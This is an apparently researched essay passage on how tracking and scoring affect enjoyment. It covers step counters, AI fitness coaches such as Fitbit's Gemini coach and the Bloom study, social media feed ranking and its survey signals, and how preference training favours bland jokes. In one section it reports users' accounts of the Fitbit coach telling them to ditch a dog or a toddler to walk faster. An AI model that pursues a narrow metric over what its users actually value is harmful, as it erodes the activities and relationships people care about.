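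People don't seem to expect these effects. When Etkin asked 104 other people whether they would like their steps counted, 88 percent said yes, and on average the group expected counting to make walking more enjoyable.

### Rewards, reasons and good news

Etkin's idea extends older research on rewards. In 1973 the psychologists Lepper, Greene and Nisbett rewarded children for coloring, and the children later colored less when no reward was offered. The usual explanation, called overjustification, is that people rewarded for an activity conclude that they do it for the reward and not because they like it. Later experiments found similar effects without any reward. Preschoolers who heard that carrots would make them good at counting ate fewer carrots and found them less tasty. Adults who thought about what yoga could do for their balance became less interested in yoga. Etkin adds that measuring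 an activity may have a similar effect, even if nobody mentions a benefit.

Psychologists still disagree about how rewards affect motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan concluded from a 1999 meta-analysis that rewards can undermine intrinsic motivation. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Flora and Brown (2021) cite rival meta-analyses and reviews that concluded rewards can increase interest, enjoyment and perhaps creativity. Flora and Brown have some stake in the answer because they work in behavior analysis, a field that depends on counting what people do.

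In the theory behind the 1999 meta-analysis, feedback such as a tracked number can either reduce or increase enjoyment of an activity, as Jin, Halvari and colleagues explain in *Self-tracking in effortful activities*. It tends to reduce enjoyment when it pressures someone toward a particular result, and to increase it when it shows her that she is good at something she chose to do. A count of colored fish is hardly evidence of skill, so Jin and colleagues tested harder tasks.

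In one experiment, 226 adults solved math problems for seven minutes, and some could see how many they had tried and how many they had got right. Seeing this score raised women's enjoyment from 4.17 to 5.06 out of 7. Men enjoyed the task less with the score (4.29, compared with 4.84 without it), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The women had expected to do less well than the men expected to, though the two groups performed equally well, so the score may have been better news for the women. An experiment with word puzzles supports this reading. Women again enjoyed the task more with a score, but not if they had just heard that they were outperforming 90 percent of participants.

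That experiment adds two more comparisons for men, and in both, enjoyment was again lower with the score, by half a point or more. None of the three drops is significant alone, but together they look much like Etkin's result. The women's results are the real exception. They suggest that the same display can help or harm depending on what the person believed about herself beforehand.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Etkin's experiments, successful or failed. Jin and colleagues came closest, but used different tasks and a more informative display. A direct replication matters because several of the original results were close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance and the tasks were short.

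On that second point, Flora and Brown argue that people who need pay to color shapes may not find it intrinsically interesting, and that ten minutes of coloring reveals little about a lifelong hobby. They surveyed 34 keen cyclists, 16 at a training camp in Mallorca and 18 in an Ohio triathlon club. All but two used a bike computer, a handlebar device that shows data such as speed, distance and heart rate. Asked whether the device made cycling more enjoyable, the Mallorca group averaged 4.93 and the triathletes 6.0, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is most positive.

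Flora and Brown conclude that their survey refutes the claim that quantification always undermines enjoyment, but Etkin didn't make that claim. The survey also can't show how the devices affected people who have quit cycling, since anyone who stopped enjoying the hobby because of a bike computer would be unlikely to attend a training camp in Mallorca. Still, it makes it hard to believe that tracking and enjoyment are generally incompatible, because the respondents have tracked their rides while cycling thousands of kilometers a year and love cycling.

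### When the number replaces the reason

The experiments concern how an activity feels, while *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a change in what people care about. One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European vacation with two old friends, John and Shelley, hoping for museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they canceled dinners when they hadn't met their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously ranked steps above art or friendship. In his account, the Fitbit's number was clearer than anything else they cared about, and no similar device measured art or friendship.

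A friendship tracker might not sell well. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, which had more than 8,000 participants, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) found that people preferred to track behavior they considered important, within their control and not very private. Intimacy fails at least the privacy criterion, so people probably won't track it even if engineers find a way to measure it.

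In Nguyen's definition, value capture begins with someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, usually a number. She adopts it unchanged, and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life. She may do this willingly. Many people buy a tracker for motivation.

Using a number as a guide isn't value capture if the person still decides whether to keep following it. Nguyen imagines wanting to feel less stiff and clumsy after too many hours at a laptop. Step counts give him an easy daily target, but after a few months he asks whether he feels any better, and he keeps, changes or drops the target accordingly. John and Shelley might have used their target this way at home but not on vacation, where they followed it even though it fit poorly.

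Someone can also keep describing her values in the old way while judging each day by the number. Nguyen calls this application capture. His example is an academic who still says he cares about truth and wisdom but judges an article's success by its citations. This would make value capture easy to miss in a survey, since John and Shelley might well have told an interviewer that friendship mattered more to them than steps.

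The vacation story is secondhand, but tracker users describe similar moments in interviews. Humphreys, Jensen and Gluchowski (2026) interviewed 11 regular users for *It's like a toxic relationship*. One felt that steps taken without the device "don't count". Another asked of exercise without statistics, "what am I doing it for?" That person and their partner start the day by asking each other how they slept, then check their watches for the answer. The question could have led one of them to confide in the other, but now it leads to a comparison of scores. The exchange may also be a pleasant ritual, and we can't tell from an interview. The researchers set out to study inner conflict, so their 11 interviews can't establish how common such feelings are.

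In his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scores are so much fun in games when they drain the life from so much else. His answer, as recounted in *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, is that players control the score. They adopt a goal for an evening, such as collecting sheep in a board game, because they enjoy trying to reach it, and they can drop it whenever they like. Nguyen gets bored within a minute when he stands beside a river with nothing to do, but he can concentrate for hours on the game of fly fishing, where he has trout to find and insects to identify.

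By this account, a step count could itself become a toy, as when two friends race to 5,000 steps around a museum, laughing at the detours. But people can't always quit tracking as freely as they can quit a board game. An employee who ignores her targets may lose her job. Some insurance companies give members fitness trackers to encourage exercise, and if an insurer tied a discount to the numbers, a member who quit would lose it.

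### From wristband to advice

Unlike a step counter, which only displays a number, an AI coach also interprets the number and suggests what to do next. In 2026 Google replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health, an app for its Fitbit trackers and Pixel Watches. It includes a Health Coach that runs on Gemini, Google's language model. The coach comments on the user's recorded activity, asks about it, and uses the answers in later advice.

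*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to turn sensor data into advice, a Stanford research app with a coach called Beebo, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A watch records steps, workouts and heart rate, and the phone stores them. In the first conversation, Beebo asks about the user's motives, past experience, obstacles and preferences. It then proposes a weekly plan that the user can change, such as a 20-minute walk at eight o'clock on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. During conversations, the model can request summaries of the watch data. Afterwards, it writes a short summary of what it learned, which the software includes in every later conversation. The app sends messages each morning and evening and 15 minutes after each planned activity. Once a week, Beebo reviews the plan with the user and suggests doing more, less or something different.

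The definition of progress affects almost all of these steps. If a coach defines progress as pace, it will set goals for pace, detect drops in pace, and interpret whatever the user tells it as helping or hindering pace.

Something like this may explain the complaints that TechRadar's *Fitbit's Gemini AI coach is giving users 'unhinged' fitness advice* collected from Reddit in June 2026. One user had walked her dog twice a day for its whole life. When the coach asked why her pace was so slow, she explained that the dog stops to sniff and pee. The coach replied that it understood, but later asked whether she could ditch the dog to speed up her walks. Another user said the coach advised her to ditch her toddler, and she turned it off.

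These anecdotes are unverified and don't show how often such advice occurs, but they illustrate a specific failure that an evaluator could test for. The coach knew about the dog but treated her as an obstacle to the walk, when for this user she was presumably much of the point of it. Offering Bernard Suits's mountain climber a helicopter would be a similar mistake, because it would take away the climb he wants to do.

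More context doesn't fix this if the goal stays the same. A TechRadar writer found that the coach kept bringing up a minor cold he had mentioned and treated a day when he hadn't worn the device as a day of full recovery. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, thought the app had improved a lot by August but that its AI still remembered too much and gave users too little control over their data.

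The advice to "ditch the dog" is so absurd that people notice it, laugh and post it online. A suggestion to try a faster route alone before work might also get someone to leave the dog behind, without anyone complaining. TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'* reported that an August 2026 update let users hide the coach. In late November, *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) still found even devoted Fitbit users put off by it. Their dislike protects their walks, though it doesn't show that a coach has to be this bad.

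Bloom's safety filters check Beebo's messages and rewrite harmful ones. They cover five kinds of harm: physical injury, body image and eating disorders, mental health, negative motivation such as guilt, and inaccurate advice. These are sensible priorities for an exercise app, but none obviously covers advice that makes an activity less fun, such as a polite, accurate and physically safe suggestion to leave the dog at home.

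### A coach that people liked

Jörke and colleagues tested Bloom in a four-week randomized trial with 54 Apple Watch owners who had low or moderate activity levels and were at least thinking about exercising more. Twenty-six used the full app. The other 28 used a version without the language model. This version had the same reflective questions, weekly plans that users made from a menu, notifications written from templates, and a picture of a garden that grew as users completed their plans.

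Both groups became more active. Across the whole sample, people walked about 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes of weekly activity doubled from 36 to 72 percent. The language model had no detectable effect on step counts. The estimated difference was 692 fewer steps a day for the coached group, with a standard error of 432, so it could easily be chance. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, and the researchers designed it mainly to learn how people experienced the coach.

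People who had Beebo talked more than the other group about enjoying exercise, gaining confidence and forgiving themselves for missed days. One began the study thinking that working out "sucks" and ended it looking forward to workouts. Another noticed that the question in Beebo's messages was "not how long did I do it, but how did it go". Several contrasted Beebo's gentleness with the pressure they had felt from human trainers or other apps, though one person complained that Beebo kept trying to talk them out of exercising.

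The evidence for greater enjoyment comes mostly from these interviews. Questionnaire ratings of how enjoyable exercise is rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale in the coached group and by 0.2 in the other group, and the researchers chose not to test the survey results for significance. The clearest difference was in participants' belief that their current activity is good for their health, which rose by 1.2 points with the coach and 0.8 without it. The study paid participants $126 to $250, which makes it harder to know how people would respond to the app in ordinary life.

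Even so, neither group's average enjoyment of exercise fell after a month in which Bloom tracked people constantly, sent them reminders and marked activities as complete. This counts against a simple prediction from Etkin's experiments, that measuring exercise always makes it feel like work and so less enjoyable. The result may be because Bloom, unlike a pedometer, doesn't set generic targets for daily steps or minutes. Beebo's prompts draw on motivational interviewing, a counseling method in which the counselor brings out the client's own reasons for changing instead of prescribing them.

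Playfulness also helped, and it didn't require a language model. People in both groups named plans, notifications and the garden as the main things that kept them going. One person preferred the garden to the rings on an Apple Watch because it was "cheerier and more fun to look at".

### Trackers in ordinary use

The case for ordinary trackers rests on a much larger body of evidence. Humphreys and colleagues cite an umbrella review, meaning a review of reviews, by Ferguson and colleagues that covered 39 papers and almost 164,000 participants. People who wore trackers took about 1,800 more steps and walked about 40 minutes more each day, and they lost about a kilogram. (The two walking figures probably come from different studies, since 1,800 steps take most people less than 20 minutes.)

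For someone who sits all day, that is a substantial benefit, and it may well support play, since a person who can climb stairs without getting out of breath can also chase her grandchildren around a garden. But the extra steps don't show whether people enjoyed them. In Etkin's experiments, people did more and enjoyed it less. Humphreys and colleagues also cite a study by Jung and Kang in which tracking fitness data was associated with a stronger sense of autonomy and, through that, more enjoyment.

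Trackers have occasionally reduced activity, mainly among young people. *Effect of commercial wearables and digital behaviour change resources* reports a randomized trial in schools in disadvantaged areas. Six months after the program ended, students who had received trackers and online support were doing less moderate and vigorous exercise than the comparison group, because of declines among the boys. The groups hadn't differed immediately after the program, which makes the later gap hard to explain. The same paper describes one earlier study in which Kerner and colleagues gave adolescents a Fitbit for five weeks. Daily exercise fell by 9.5 minutes, which the researchers attributed to a loss of autonomous motivation, the sense of exercising by choice.

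Adults who use a tracker for years often describe feeling more relaxed about it. In focus groups with older people, *The Use of Wearable Activity Trackers Among Older Adults* found that long-term users credited their own motivation and treated the device as a secondary aid. This is close to the reflective control that Nguyen describes. As with the cyclists, though, people who came to hate their trackers would have stopped using them, so they wouldn't appear among the long-term users.

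### When coaching helps enjoyment and when it harms it

How tracking affects enjoyment seems to depend most on why the person is doing the activity. In another study, Etkin had 300 people read and gave half of them the goal of reading as many pages as possible. A page count lowered enjoyment for people without the goal and tended to raise it for people with the goal, though the increase was only marginally significant (p = .079).

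This would explain why the evidence looks mixed. Bloom's participants joined the study because they wanted to exercise more, and some of them didn't like exercise, so they had a goal to reach and little enjoyment to lose. Many keen cyclists want to get faster, and a bike computer shows them whether they have. The woman with the dog wasn't trying to improve at anything. The same person might run on a treadmill on Tuesday to get fit and wander through the woods on Sunday because she likes it. A wristband records both as exercise. An AI coach built on a language model could ask her which is which, and then not coach her on the Sunday walk.

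People can enjoy learning from a score that they are better at a difficult task than they feared, as the women in the study by Jin and colleagues did. They learn nothing they wanted to know from a bare count of something easy. A coach therefore has more to offer someone learning to swim than someone who floats about in the sea.

Control matters too, but having a choice at the beginning isn't enough. Etkin's students chose their pedometers and still enjoyed walking less. They also tracked for only a day, while Nguyen's test is whether someone asks, after a few months, if the number is doing her any good. Stopping may also have a downside. People who had seen a page count read less once it disappeared than people who had never seen one, so Etkin thinks that someone who has begun tracking an activity may be better off continuing. The experiment measured only the following two minutes, and nobody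 knows whether the effect would last for a week. But hiding the coach may not immediately make a walk feel the way it did before.

An AI coach can change how people view unproductive time. *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment* found in experiments that prompting people to think of leisure as wasteful made them enjoy it less when they did it for its own sake. Prompting them to think of it as productive didn't make them enjoy it more. A coach that calls a lazy afternoon a missed opportunity could therefore make it less enjoyable, and praising it as valuable recovery might not help.

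One Bloom participant had always thought of digging holes in the garden as just gardening. After four weeks with Beebo, the participant saw it as exercise and felt more confident, having previously believed that "I'm not doing enough". The new label helped this person, but it might lead someone who gardens purely for pleasure to start treating gardening as a workout, particularly if the app began to track the digging.

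## How ranked feeds treat entertainment and posts from friends

Social media feeds rank posts by scores that users never see. A woman who opens Facebook may find three videos by strangers above a photo from her sister, and she can't tell how close their scores were. The recommender system that ordered those posts affects both humor and intimacy, because it picks many of the jokes she sees in a day and also which friends she hears from.

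### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* sets out the steps for Reels, the short videos that Facebook recommends to each user. The system gathers candidate videos, and a lightweight model narrows them to roughly 10 to 100. Further models predict how the user will respond to each one. The system then turns those predictions into one score per video and puts the highest scores at the top. In many feeds the score is a weighted sum:

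score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted chance that this person will react to this post in a particular way, such as by commenting. Each w is the weight the company gives that reaction.

Suppose a system predicts only whether someone will look at a post for 30 seconds and whether they will comment on it. It is ranking a stranger's comedy clip and a friend's photo. The numbers in this example are invented, and looking always has a weight of 1.

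| | Stranger's comedy clip | Friend's photo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 30-second look | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Score if a comment has a weight of 3 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Score if a comment has a weight of 5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The clip ranks first at the lower weight, and the photo ranks first at the higher one. The order flips at a weight of about 4.4, although the posts and the person are the same.

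The score leaves out any reaction that nobody predicts. If the photo makes her laugh and she phones her friend about it that evening, the call adds nothing to the score. The photo may still score well if people who laugh also tend to comment. Play gets the same indirect protection when it leaves people pleasantly tired and so improves their sleep score.

Engineers choose the weights to raise a target, and they use three kinds. Engagement is what people do on the app, such as clicking, liking, commenting and watching. Survey answers are what people say about a post when the app asks them. Longer-term outcomes include retention (whether people come back) and reported wellbeing. Companies have engagement data on nearly every post but survey answers on very few. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the answers as sparse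 but of high quality, so the usual method is to train a model on them to predict the rest.

Retention and wellbeing can diverge. Someone who spends Saturday playing cards with her neighbors and never opens the app has a good day by most wellbeing measures, but her absence slightly lowers the app's retention.

### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favor what it called meaningful social interactions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that posts from businesses, brands and media were "crowding out the personal moments" that connect people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and to find that time more valuable.

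In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published Facebook's point system for ranking posts, based on internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. To try to account for closeness, Facebook also adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

People write long comments both when a friend has a baby and when a stranger insults their politics. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage because it now helped their posts succeed. The researchers also warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was causal Goodhart, because comments are a sign of closeness and not its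 cause. Adversarial Goodhart followed once publishers adapted.

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had for a time counted every emoji reaction, including the laughing face and the angry one, as five likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the angry face's weight to zero. The laughing face is similarly ambiguous, because people click it for both a friend's pun and a stranger's humiliation. A ranking formula that gives both the same weight will favor whichever is easier to find.

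These findings mostly concern news and politics, and they leave open whether the change brought any friends closer together.

### How much of the feed friends still fill

The best public statistics on friends' posts come from an antitrust opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), which draws on Meta's internal data for the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, had accused Meta of holding a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family, and it lost the case in November 2025.

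| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent viewing friends' content, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Share of posts in the main feed that are friends' original posts | Under 15% | 5% |
| Fall in friends' share of time over the previous two years | Almost a quarter | More than a third |
| Growth in Reels' share of time over the same two years | More than doubled | More than tripled |

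Another Meta document puts friends' share of posts in Facebook's main feed at 25 percent, possibly because it counts posts that friends reshare. A decade earlier, both apps mainly showed posts from friends. Seven years after Facebook set out to protect personal moments, people spent most of their time on Instagram watching strangers' videos, and such videos were the most-used part of Facebook.

The court rejected the claim that engagement ranking pushed out friends' posts, though the table could be read as evidence for it. People post less in public than they used to and send more private messages. Their friend lists are out of date and include many people they barely know. According to an Instagram presentation, the ranking algorithm was unlikely to be the cause, and the company was "running out of" friends' posts to show. Meta also earned less from Reels in the short term because it showed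 fewer ads there, which makes it hard to believe that the company forced them on unwilling viewers.

Some of the lost posts may have moved to group chats. An in-joke suits a chat of six people better than a page that a thousand acquaintances can read. Sharing it in the chat instead lowers friends' share of feed time but may strengthen the friendship.

The share of time spent on friends' posts can also fall without the minutes falling. When Meta added Reels to Instagram, it withheld them from a comparison group, and users who had Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on the app. Someone who used to spend 30 minutes a day there, 10 of them on friends' posts, might spend 45 once she has Reels. If she still spends 10 on friends' posts, their share drops from 33 to 22 percent. The extra 15 minutes replaced something else, perhaps television or a phone call to one of those friends, and time on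 the app doesn't show which.

### Do people want more from their friends?

Users say on surveys that they want to see more of their friends' posts, but the District Court thought their behavior did not match. Facebook had increased friends' content by 20 percent in some people's feeds and reduced it by 20 percent in others'. Time on the app was virtually unchanged in both cases, whereas Reels had raised it enormously. The court concluded that people come for videos picked just for them, and that Meta was giving its customers what they want.

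This is a convincing account of what holds people's attention, but a weaker one of what they value, partly because time on the app responds so little to things that people clearly care about. Users dislike ads, as the same opinion accepts, yet when Facebook removed every ad from some people's feeds, they spent only 7 percent more time there. A change of one fifth in friends' posts could therefore matter to people and barely affect how long they spend on the app. The change was also small, since with friends' posts at 15 percent of a feed, an increase of one fifth takes them to 18 percent.

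The test can be read in Meta's favor or against it. Time spent on Facebook didn't fall when it showed more of friends' content, so the company could apparently have given users what they asked for with almost no loss of viewing time, at least while there were enough posts to show.

A test that changes only some people's feeds would also miss most of the feedback between what feeds show and what people post, because it leaves most posters' audiences much as they were. A person who posts a silly photo hopes that friends will respond. If a feed shows the photo to fewer of them, she gets fewer replies and may not post next time, which leaves the feed with less to show. The court itself found that the growth of recommended video and the decline of public posting reinforced each other.

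The FTC has appealed, and in May 2026 it argued that the judge should have considered whether Meta was a monopoly when the agency sued rather than when the case came to trial, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. That dispute doesn't affect the figures on viewing time.

Strangers' videos can bring friends together too. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all let users send videos to each other, and two people who trade absurd clips all week are sharing jokes. Neowin's *Meta updates Facebook Reels with new recommendations engine and other features* describes small profile pictures on Facebook's Reels that show which friends liked a video and open a private chat when tapped. Whether such a feed adds to a friendship probably depends on how often watching a video leads to a message. Meta could count those messages more easily than almost anyone, but the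 count would be a poor measure of how close the friends feel.

### Asking people about a video

Meta's newer systems use survey answers as well as engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a model trained on answers to one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Each day the app asks a random selection of users, who answer on a five-point scale. Engineers reduce the answers to two categories and train a small model to predict them from the main ranking model's predictions. The small model estimates the probability that a user is satisfied with a given video, and the final scoring formula uses that probability as one more input. A high probability gives the video a modest boost, and a low one moves it down.

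Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had marked as matching a person's interests, only 48.3 percent matched by that person's own survey rating. The new model raised the figure to 63.2 percent. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ratings fell by 6.84 percent. Better ratings were expected, because the model was trained on the same question. The 5.2 percent rise in total engagement is more informative, as is the fact that people saw more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular. Engagement ranking had apparently been showing people some generic entertainment that they neither wanted nor responded to especially well.

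In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and their Meta colleagues tried a different question, asking users how likely they were to come back to the app for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared them with answers to the interest question and to "Was this video worth your time?" They wanted to know which answers best predicted whether someone would come back to watch videos the next day. A model without survey answers was right 78 percent of the time. Adding the question about returning raised that to 83 percent, while the other two questions made no significant difference.

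They then built a model to predict the answer for any user and video, and used it to adjust the existing ranking score:

final score = base score + α, if p is above 0.76

final score = base score − β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

p is the predicted chance that the user would say she is likely to return for more, and α and β set the strength of the adjustment. Videos with intermediate values of p keep their score. With invented values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.1 and one with p = 0.30 loses 0.04, which is enough to reverse the order of two videos with close scores.

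During a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, or about one extra visit in 3,300, with a margin of error nearly as large as the effect. Users marked videos "not interested" 2.6 percent less often and reported content 1.4 percent less often. These improvements are small, but they add up on a platform with billions of users. Bakhshi and colleagues caution, however, that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish longer-run value to the user.

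The comparison also shows how a company might drop a better survey question. Asking users whether a video was worth their time comes closer to measuring what they got out of it than asking whether they'll be back. But a company that judges survey questions by how well they predict return visits would keep the question about coming back and drop the one about time.

None of the three questions mentions friends or laughter, though answers to each may reflect them to some degree.

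| Question | A shared joke | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Does this video match your interests? | Registers if the viewer already likes that kind of humor | Registers only if a friend's interests count as hers |
| Was this video worth your time? | Registers if she enjoyed it, whatever the topic | May register if the video led to a conversation before she answered |
| Will you return for more posts like this? | Registers if she expects more jokes as good | Registers only as a reason to open the app |

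The interest question works particularly poorly for humor. If people laugh at violated expectations, as the incongruity theory holds, some of the funniest videos will be about subjects they had no interest in. A viewer who has never thought about curling may laugh hard at a curling video and then truthfully answer that it matches her interests "a little". Meta counts mood and motivation as part of interest, which would help if respondents understood the question that broadly.

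The survey's ability to support closeness is limited more by which posts the model can choose from than by how the question is worded. Reels come entirely from accounts that the viewer has neither friended nor followed, so even a perfect survey model could give her better videos by strangers but couldn't include her sister's photo. To learn anything about the tradeoff between the two, Meta would have to ask about her whole feed or her week instead of one video at a time.

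### A large test of prosocial feeds

Some researchers have replaced the ranking target altogether on live platforms, without the companies' help. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, built a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, X and Reddit and rearranged, replaced or added to them before users saw them. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives in a six-month experiment around the 2024 presidential election. They mainly aimed to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, and the alternatives reduced it slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations.

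They measured wellbeing with the WHO-5. They also asked whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, people had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

| Alternative feed | Wellbeing | Experience on the platforms |
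|---|---|---|
| Moves constructive posts up | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Moves constructive posts up and toxic posts down | 0.003 | −0.016 |
| Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | 0.013 | −0.064* |
| Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.013 | −0.010 |
| Adds reliable news | −0.016 | −0.068* |
| All five together | −0.003 | −0.038* |

The overall effect on wellbeing was close to zero, and the margin of error rules out effects much larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. The experiment changed only desktop browsing, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a company that changed the feed on phones too might see a larger effect.

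Out of the few minutes a day that the extension recorded, participants spent 0.37 minutes less on Facebook (roughly 7 percent), 0.2 less on Reddit (roughly 11 percent) and 0.32 more on X (roughly 11 percent). Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, quotes Stray as saying that the team doesn't know why. Stafford guesses that X had become so infuriating that the new feeds came as a relief. People don't always spend less time on a feed that its designers consider healthier.

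Of the questions in these studies, the one about meaningful connection comes closest to measuring intimacy. Stray and colleagues originally listed it as a separate outcome, but later combined it with the other three questions because all four come from the same established survey. That choice is defensible, but it means the published decline could come from less connection, less learning or more unpleasant news. The two feeds with clear declines both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, and the researchers suggest that these may have displaced posts that users valued.

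### What a better target could do to silly posts

A feed that ranked for wellbeing might treat jokes as low-value content. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens, but the prosocial experiment includes two working examples of how it could.

The designers of the feed that challenged stereotypes used GPT-4o to rate candidate posts on several qualities. They rejected posts that scored 0.4 or more for frivolity. They also screened out sarcasm on X and Facebook and satire on Reddit, where jokes often depend on knowing the community. These rules were sensible for posts added to strangers' feeds, and they applied only to those additions, so silly posts about cats that were already in a feed stayed in place. But a friend's joke about the election could have been removed, because the system replaced the most political fifth of each feed.

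The two feeds that moved constructive posts up used a weighted sum, and Stray and colleagues published the weights. Reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity each had a weight of one sixth. The version that also moved toxic posts down gave fearmongering and stereotyping a weight of minus one sixth each. Insults, threats, identity attacks and general toxicity each had a weight of minus one eighth, and three other qualities, including moral outrage, had smaller negative weights.

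Intimate posts do fairly well under this formula. A friend's post about her father's illness would score for personal story and probably attract compassionate comments, which would also rise. The formula has no term for humor, so a pun gains nothing for being funny and ranks below earnest posts, even though nobody set out to penalize it. Teasing does worse. Suppose a man greets his oldest friend with "you absolute idiot, happy birthday", and the software rates the comment 0.8 for insult and 0.8 for toxicity. The comment loses 0.2, more than a perfect score for compassion would add. McGraw and Warren's account of humor as benign violation explains the mistake, since the software detects the violation but not that it is benign.

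The designers had noticed such problems and dropped three ratings. The ratings for profanity and flirtation flagged too many constructive posts, and the one for nuance mostly measured comment length. Checking what a rating responds to before giving it a weight is slow, but here it kept a penalty on flirting out of people's feeds for six months.

Nobody yet knows whether any of the five feeds reduced the number of jokes people saw. The team recorded 196 million items that participants viewed, so someone could find out by sampling posts from each group and having people judge which are funny.

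### When a kind message trains the feed

A company that leaves its ranking alone and only adds a few posts that are good for people may still cause unintended effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between one and five in the morning, boosted clips of celebrities urging viewers to get some rest. The platform chose at random who received the boost, so the researchers could measure its effect. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

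Their explanation is that many viewers liked celebrities more than the recommender system had estimated. The system had rarely shown them celebrity clips, so it had collected too few reactions to correct its estimate. When viewers watched the campaign's clips, the system updated its estimate and filled their feeds with more clips like the ones they had stayed up to watch. A sleep score would have shown the harm, but a count of people who had received a reminder to rest would have made the campaign look successful.

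The same mechanism could work in favor of friends. If a feed seldom shows someone her cousin's posts, the platform has little evidence of how she would respond to them, and a low estimate of her interest can persist untested. Luo and colleagues point out that a platform can use temporary boosts to discover preferences that its ordinary ranking would miss. A few weeks of extra posts from certain people might show that she ignores most old classmates but always answers her cousin. Facebook's test of showing people 20 percent more content from friends averaged over both kinds of relationship, so it could have found no change in total time even if some of those posts mattered a great deal to her.

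## What preference training and content filters do to jokes

Unlike a feed, which selects jokes people have already made, a chatbot writes its own. The complaint that AI makes humor blander combines three claims: language models write dull jokes, people who use them joke less, and wellbeing targets are the cause. Most of the research concerns only the models' jokes. Preference training could make these duller by favoring jokes that nobody minds over jokes that some people love, and content filters could do so by removing jokes that look like abuse.

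### Jokes for the average rater

Suppose 100 people rate two wedding jokes out of 10. Nobody loves the mild joke, but everyone gives it a 6. Forty people love the sharp joke and give it a 10, while the other 60 give it a 2. The mild joke has the higher average, 6 to 5.2.

Preference training can turn this small gap into a large one. The reward is a prediction of how people would rate an answer, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from the standard formula for the best balance between reward and penalty:

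new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure. If the reward is the average rating and β is 0.2, the mild joke becomes exp(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 55 times as likely as the sharp one.

| | Mild joke | Sharp joke |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 40 people | 6 | 10 |
| Rating from the other 60 | 6 | 2 |
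| Average rating | 6 | 5.2 |
| Share of jokes told before training | 50% | 50% |
| Share after training, β = 0.2 | 98% | 2% |

These numbers are illustrative. With a β of 0.8, the final mix would be 73 to 27. Averaging works against minority tastes rather than sharpness itself. If 60 people had loved the sharp joke instead of 40, it would have averaged 6.8 and taken 98 percent of the mix at the original β.

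Personalization would also change the result. If a system could tell the two groups apart, it could give each its favorite, raising the average rating from 6 to 7.6. People do this when they save a joke for the one friend who will appreciate it.

Raters usually pick the better of two answers instead of giving scores. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that after training on these choices, the probability of an answer preferred by a share p of raters is proportional to its original probability times p^(1/β). They report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which isn't comparable with the 0.2 above because the reward has different units. If two answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, a 60–40 split in taste becomes about 98 to 2, and an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999 percent for the majority.

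Choosing between two jokes also doesn't record how strongly people feel. If everyone had given the mild joke a 5, the sharp one would have had the higher average rating, 5.2 to 5, but 60 of the 100 people would still have picked the mild one.

In practice, training may stop well short of the formula's optimum, and people judge humor less consistently than in the example. When three people compared 60 pairs of jokes for *HumorGen* (2026), all three agreed on 31.7 percent of the pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had chosen at random.

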